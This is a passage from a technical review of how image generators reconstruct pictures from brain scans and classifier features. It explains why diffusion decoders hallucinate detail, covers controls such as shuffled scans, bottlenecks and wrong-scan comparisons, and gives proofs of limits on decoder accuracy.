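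Deeprecon also includes simple geometric shapes, which volunteers saw only in the test. The diffusion systems turned these into realistic scenes. The shapes had no photographic detail, so all such detail in the output was hallucinated. iCNN's reconstructions were faithful on both datasets.

NSD is easier because its test photographs closely resemble its training photographs. The CLIP features of its captions form about 40 clusters, such as giraffes, airplanes and tennis, and the training and test sets cover the same clusters. When Shirakawa and colleagues removed one cluster from training and tested on it, often none of the predictions landed in the right cluster.

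The mathematics of linear regression helps explain this failure. Let the rows of X be the training scans and the rows of Y the matching features. For a new scan x, ridge regression with penalty λ predicts

ŷ = Yᵀm, where m = X(XᵀX + λI)⁻¹x.

The prediction is a weighted sum of the training features, with the weights in m. If the training photographs show only giraffes and airplanes, every prediction is a mixture of giraffe and airplane features, whatever the volunteer saw. Shirakawa and colleagues call this "output dimension collapse". It acts as a second prior, before the generator receives any input.

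Zhang, Liang and Zhou (2026), in *Seeing Without Seeing*, a review of attempts to reconstruct imagined pictures, note that weighted sums can in principle reach any feature vector if the training examples are varied enough, but in practice the penalty still pulls predictions toward the main directions in the training features. More data of the same kind doesn't solve the problem. In Shirakawa and colleagues' simulations, a translator trained on 500,000 examples from a few clusters never recognized a new cluster. The number of training clusters it needed grew roughly in proportion to the number of feature dimensions.

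### Pictures from shuffled scans

For each test photograph, Takagi and Nishimoto had generated five images and shown the one most similar to the original. Shirakawa and colleagues repeated this procedure with scans that contained no information about the photograph. They shuffled each voxel's values separately across the test photographs, so each voxel kept its usual range but the pattern for any one photograph was random. Some of the best-of-five images still looked like convincing reconstructions, even when both the autoencoder features and the caption features came from shuffled scans.

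The selection step uses the original photograph, so it adds information that the scans lack. Suppose each output falls at random into one of 40 equally common thematic clusters. A single output then has the right theme 2.5% of the time, but at least one of five has it about 12% of the time (1 − (39/40)⁵). Anyone who also chooses which photographs to show will find several good matches in a large test set.

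Shirakawa and colleagues give examples but no success rate, so their experiment shows that convincing matches can arise without any signal, but not how often this happens. Takagi and Nishimoto later switched to showing three randomly chosen images out of the five.

People are easily misled by such pictures because realism used to be a sign of accuracy. Let T be the event that a reconstruction is true to what the person saw, and R the event that it looks realistic. If true reconstructions nearly always look realistic, Bayes' rule gives

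P(T|R) ≈ P(T) / P(R).

Suppose 5% of a system's reconstructions are true, and all of those look realistic. If only 6% of all its reconstructions look realistic, a realistic one has an 83% chance of being true. If a better generator makes 95% look realistic, that chance falls to about 5%, although the system decodes the brain recordings no worse than before.

### True features instead of predicted ones

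The generator could get the picture wrong even with a perfect translator. To test this, Shirakawa and colleagues gave each generator the photograph's true features instead of features decoded from brain scans. The diffusion systems produced pictures with similar content that didn't look much like the original, while iCNN's pictures closely resembled it.

They then tested each kind of feature in Brain-Diffuser separately. The VDVAE features alone gave an image very similar to the original, but the images that the diffusion model made from CLIP features differed from it significantly. The final diffusion step therefore seems to make an initially accurate image less accurate.

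For classifier features, this test is ordinary inversion, and it has the same ambiguity. If a reconstruction is missing details, CLIP's features may not contain them, or the diffusion model may not use them. VDVAE has an advantage because it is trained to reproduce images.

Shirakawa and colleagues also inverted individual layers of VGG19, which has 19 layers, from their exact features. They compared three priors and judged by eye how deep they could go before the original was no longer recoverable:

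| Prior | Deepest layer with reasonable recovery |
|---|---|
| Total variation on pixels | About 11 |
| Untrained network (*Deep Image Prior*) | 13 |
| Dosovitskiy and Brox's trained generator | 15 |

They conclude that much of the pixel-level information survives almost to the end of the network. The gain from layer 11 to layer 13 is good evidence for this, because neither of those priors was trained on photographs. The generator was, so some of what appears in its layer 15 reconstructions may come from its training rather than from the features. VGG19's first 16 layers are all convolutional, so the result doesn't extend to the fully connected layers, where AlexNet's reconstructions became much worse.

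Recovering an image well from exact features doesn't guarantee recovering it well from the features a translator predicts from a brain scan. Onoo and colleagues found that VGG19's features tolerate much less noise at the start of the fifth block (layer 13) than at the start of the third. The translator's errors could easily exceed the limit at layer 13.

### Fifty numbers from a brain scan

*BrainBits* (Mayo, Wang and colleagues, 2024) measured how much of a scan these systems need by putting a bottleneck in the translator. One linear map reduces about 14,000 voxels from the visual areas of the brain to L numbers, and another predicts the generator's features from them. The two maps are trained together, so the L numbers keep the information that most helps the prediction. Varying L shows how quickly the pictures improve as more of the signal gets through.

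They also measured a random baseline and a ceiling. For the random baseline, they trained and ran the same system on random numbers instead of scans, which shows what the prior achieves by itself. For the ceiling, they gave the generator the true features. The table shows their results for Brain-Diffuser, and higher is better on every measure. DreamSim is a learned measure of visual similarity.

| Measure | Random baseline | Ceiling | Share of full performance with L = 50 |
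|---|---|---|---|
| DreamSim | 0.15 | 0.75 | 75% |
| CLIP similarity | 0.48 | 0.88 | 95% |
| SSIM | 0.15 | 0.30 | 100% |
| Pixel correlation | 0.05 | 0.70 | 89% |

Fifty numbers are enough to get most of the performance. They are partly redundant, since about 16 independent directions account for 95% of their variation, compared with 2,257 for the original scans. So few numbers can hardly specify the leaves of a tree or the folds in a shirt, and Mayo and colleagues attribute many of the details to the diffusion model's prior.

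The baselines help interpret the percentages in the last column. Random input already gives a CLIP similarity of 0.48, more than half the ceiling, so a system could reach a large share of its full score without using the scan. DreamSim has a lower baseline relative to its ceiling, and on this metric the bottleneck reduces performance by a quarter.

Mayo and colleagues tried to predict properties of the photograph from the bottleneck to see what information it contains. Small bottlenecks were enough to predict brightness, contrast and edge strength, and larger ones improved these predictions little. Predictions of the main object's category, however, kept improving as the bottleneck grew.

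A narrow bottleneck doesn't necessarily discard useful signal, because much of the rest of the scan may be noise. The number of dimensions is also only a rough measure of information, since each of the 50 values is a 32-bit number.

### Comparing the right scan with a wrong one

A common test of reconstructions is pairwise identification, which checks whether a reconstruction is more similar to its own original than to another test image. Shirakawa and colleagues show how generous this test is. Suppose the test set has k equally common categories, and the system always gets the category right but knows nothing else. It then has to guess when both images come from the same category and is right otherwise, so its accuracy is

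(1/k) · 0.5 + (1 − 1/k).

The score is 75% for two categories, 95% for ten and almost 99% for 40, which is about the number of clusters in NSD. The system could therefore draw the same image for every picture in a category, such as one giraffe for all giraffe pictures, and still score nearly 100%.

The review by Zhang and colleagues proposes a control for this. One runs the finished system twice with the same random seed, once with the right scan and once with a wrong one, and compares both outputs with the same original:

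Λ = score with the right scan − score with the wrong scan.

The wrong scan can come from any other picture or from another picture in the same category. For example, suppose a system scores 85% with the scan recorded for the right giraffe picture, 75% with the scan for another giraffe picture and 50% with the scan for an airplane picture. Of the 35 points between the first score and the last, 25 come from the category alone and 10 depend on which giraffe the person saw. Even those 10 points don't show that any particular detail is correct.

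Some studies already use part of this idea by showing people two reconstructions from the same system, one of them made from a different brain pattern, and asking which better matches the original. Both reconstructions rely on the same prior, so people can't find the right one just by picking the more realistic image. Zhang and colleagues compiled results for MindEye2, a recent diffusion system. People chose correctly 83% of the time when volunteers had seen the picture, but only 57% when volunteers had imagined it, which is not far above the 50% expected from guessing.

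Zhang and colleagues have not yet validated Λ on independent data. They checked how ten studies of mental imagery reported their methods. One study fully reported a suitable control with uninformative data, and five partly reported one. None reported the true-feature test, which applies only to studies that use an image generator.

### The same tests on classifier features

Classifier features are exact and easy to compute for any photograph. No translator adds errors or confines the features to a few clusters. One can also re-encode a reconstruction, or recolor an object in the input and compute the features again. With a person, either test would require another scanning session.

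The wrong-scan control can easily be adapted by giving the decoder another photograph's features. An unrelated photograph would reveal little, since the recolored apple already showed that decoders respond to their input, so a photograph of the same class is a harder test. *FeatInv* used a similar control, a comparison with images made from class names alone, and by that measure ResNet-50's features added nothing beyond the class.

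Shuffled features would also improve on the random-network control that Bordes and colleagues used, because they have no connection to the photograph.

The random baseline depends on the type of decoder. A decoder trained on squared error has a baseline of 71%, the image-space error of the average image. A perfect sampler would draw an unrelated photograph, so its baseline is about 100%. An error of 60% is therefore a small improvement for the first decoder and a large one for the second.

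The ceiling needs a different definition because the decoder already receives the true features. One option is to train the same decoder on features known to preserve the image well, such as an autoencoder's, and see how much detail it can reproduce.

Bottlenecks are more informative for classifiers than for brains, because with a classifier, noise can't explain why extra numbers don't help. If reconstructions stop improving at 50 numbers, either the rest of the features contain little information about the image or the decoder fails to use them. The quality measure has to compare each reconstruction with its own original. FID would be a poor choice, since it stayed low when Perera and colleagues compressed the features heavily.

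### A limit on every decoder

The half-distance limit mentioned with the apple example has a short proof. Let y be a deterministic decoder's output for two images x₁ and x₂ that have the same features. By the triangle inequality,

‖x₁ − x₂‖ ≤ ‖x₁ − y‖ + ‖y − x₂‖.

The two errors on the right add up to at least ‖x₁ − x₂‖, so the decoder is off by at least half the distance between the images for at least one of them.

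Two gray photographs of a wall, each 200 × 200 pixels, are identical except for a 10 × 10 pixel mark in one of them that is 80 gray levels darker than the wall. The distance between the photographs is √(100 × 80²) = 800, so a decoder that returns the same image for both has an error of at least 400 on one of them. Its error is 400 on both if it draws the mark at half strength, but 0 on the marked photograph and 800 on the other if it draws the mark at full strength.

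Averaged over the whole image, an error of 400 is a root-mean-square error of only two gray levels per pixel, and a completely invented mark would add only four. Image-space error can therefore be tiny even when the decoder has invented the one detail a viewer cares about. *On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems* recommends measuring the error only within the region of interest, where it would be 40 gray levels for the half-strength mark and 80 for the invented one.

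The limit also applies to every image that a sampler draws, although some of its images will show the mark and others won't.

### When a realistic decoder has to hallucinate

The 2026 paper takes the half-distance limit from earlier work and adds conditions under which a decoder will invent a detail. It allows for noise and nonlinear measurements, such as classifiers. The decoder receives y = f(x) + e, where f is the measurement and the noise e is smaller than some ε. A hallucination occurs when the original is x, the decoder returns x + d, where d is the invented detail, and both images are realistic.

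The paper calls a decoder consistent if measuring its output gives y again to within the noise. Both f(x) and f(x + d) are then within ε of y, so

‖f(x + d) − f(x)‖ ≤ 2ε.

A consistent decoder can therefore add false detail only if it barely changes the measurement. For classifier features, ε is essentially zero, so the detail must leave the features unchanged. Any other false detail causes a mismatch when the picture is re-encoded, unless a second error cancels it. Real decoders are far from consistent, since about half of Teterwak and colleagues' reconstructions changed class.

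The paper also proves that accuracy on one image can cause a hallucination on another. Suppose there is no noise, and a dog with a red collar and the same dog without one have identical features. If a deterministic decoder draws the collar correctly for the first dog, it must also draw it for the second. More generally, a consistent decoder whose outputs are always realistic and nearly identical to each other will invent a detail for some original whenever the measurement allows one. A blurry average avoids this because it isn't realistic, and a sampler can avoid it by producing varied images.

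To estimate how large such details can be, the researchers search a dataset for images that fit the same measurement and find the two that differ most. The search needs no decoder, but the dataset must contain images with nearly identical measurements. Among more than 16,500 slices from brain MRI scans, they found no suitable pair. For satellite photographs, the search worked after they cut the images into about 100,000 small patches. Suitable pairs of whole photographs would probably also be hard to find for classifier features, because these features rarely match closely.

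For MRI, the researchers made their own pairs by taking a detail from one scan, removing the part that the measurement would register, and pasting the rest into another scan. Blood vessels and a cyst added this way looked realistic but did not visibly change the decoder's reconstruction. If the altered scan had been the true one, the decoder would have missed the cyst. A larger mass looked considerably different after the same procedure, because the measurement registers much of it.

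This pasting method works only for linear measurements, so it can't be applied directly to a classifier. Behrmann and colleagues made a comparable pair for a neural network by altering digits so that they looked like different numbers but had the same first-layer features.

Another experiment shows the effect of noise. The researchers trained three decoders to restore blurred, low-resolution handwritten digits with no noise, some noise and twice as much noise, leaving the digits 1, 3 and 4 out of training. The decoder trained without noise produced no hallucinations on the first 100 test images, even though these included the missing digits. The other two produced some, such as a 9 in place of a 4, and the one trained with the most noise produced the most.

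No two digits in the dataset have the same low-resolution version, so an exact input leaves no ambiguity about which digit it came from, but noise can hide the small differences between inputs. Exact classifier features also distinguish any two images whose features differ. If the differences are tiny, though, a decoder may still confuse the images, as it would with noisy input.

### Comparing the curvature of the prior and the data

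Sampson and Melchior (2023), in *Spotting Hallucinations in Inverse Problems with Data-Driven Priors*, try to show where in a picture the prior dominates. Their reconstruction maximizes the sum of two terms, the log-likelihood, which measures agreement with the data, and the log-prior. Each term has a curvature at the solution, which describes how sharply it falls when a pixel changes. A sharp peak determines the pixel's value tightly, and a flat one hardly restricts it. For each pixel, the score is

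ΔF = curvature of the log-prior − curvature of the log-likelihood,

with both curvatures counted as positive at a peak. A positive score means that the prior determines the pixel more strongly than the data do.

For a single pixel with Gaussian noise and a Gaussian prior, the curvature of each distribution is 1 divided by its variance. If the standard deviation is 10 for the noise and 5 for the prior, the curvatures are 0.01 and 0.04, and the score is +0.03. The best estimate is a weighted average in which the prior has 80% of the weight.

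Sampson and Melchior tested the score on an image of a galaxy after deleting its right half. A diffusion model trained on about 600,000 galaxy images served as the prior. As expected, the data dominated on the left and the prior on most of the right. On the right near the galaxy's center, however, the score was close to zero. The prior constrained the pixels there less tightly than those in the dark outskirts. A score near zero can therefore mean that neither the data nor the prior determines a pixel well.

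The calculation took about a quarter of a second on a laptop. It requires a measurement with computable derivatives, a condition most classifiers meet, and an accurate prior, because taking another derivative amplifies errors in the prior.

Exact features cause a more basic problem. If one assumes a small noise level σ in the features, the likelihood's curvature at pixel i is

Σⱼ (∂Φⱼ/∂xᵢ)² / σ².

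As σ approaches zero, this grows without limit for every pixel that affects at least one feature. The score would then attribute almost the whole picture to the data, even though many different images share the same features.

The score goes wrong here because it measures each pixel separately. Suppose a feature records only the sum of two pixels. Changing either pixel alone changes the feature, so both seem well determined, but (100, 0) and (50, 50) give the same sum. The full curvature matrix would show that the two pixels can change together without changing the feature, but for AlexNet's input it has about 24 billion entries.
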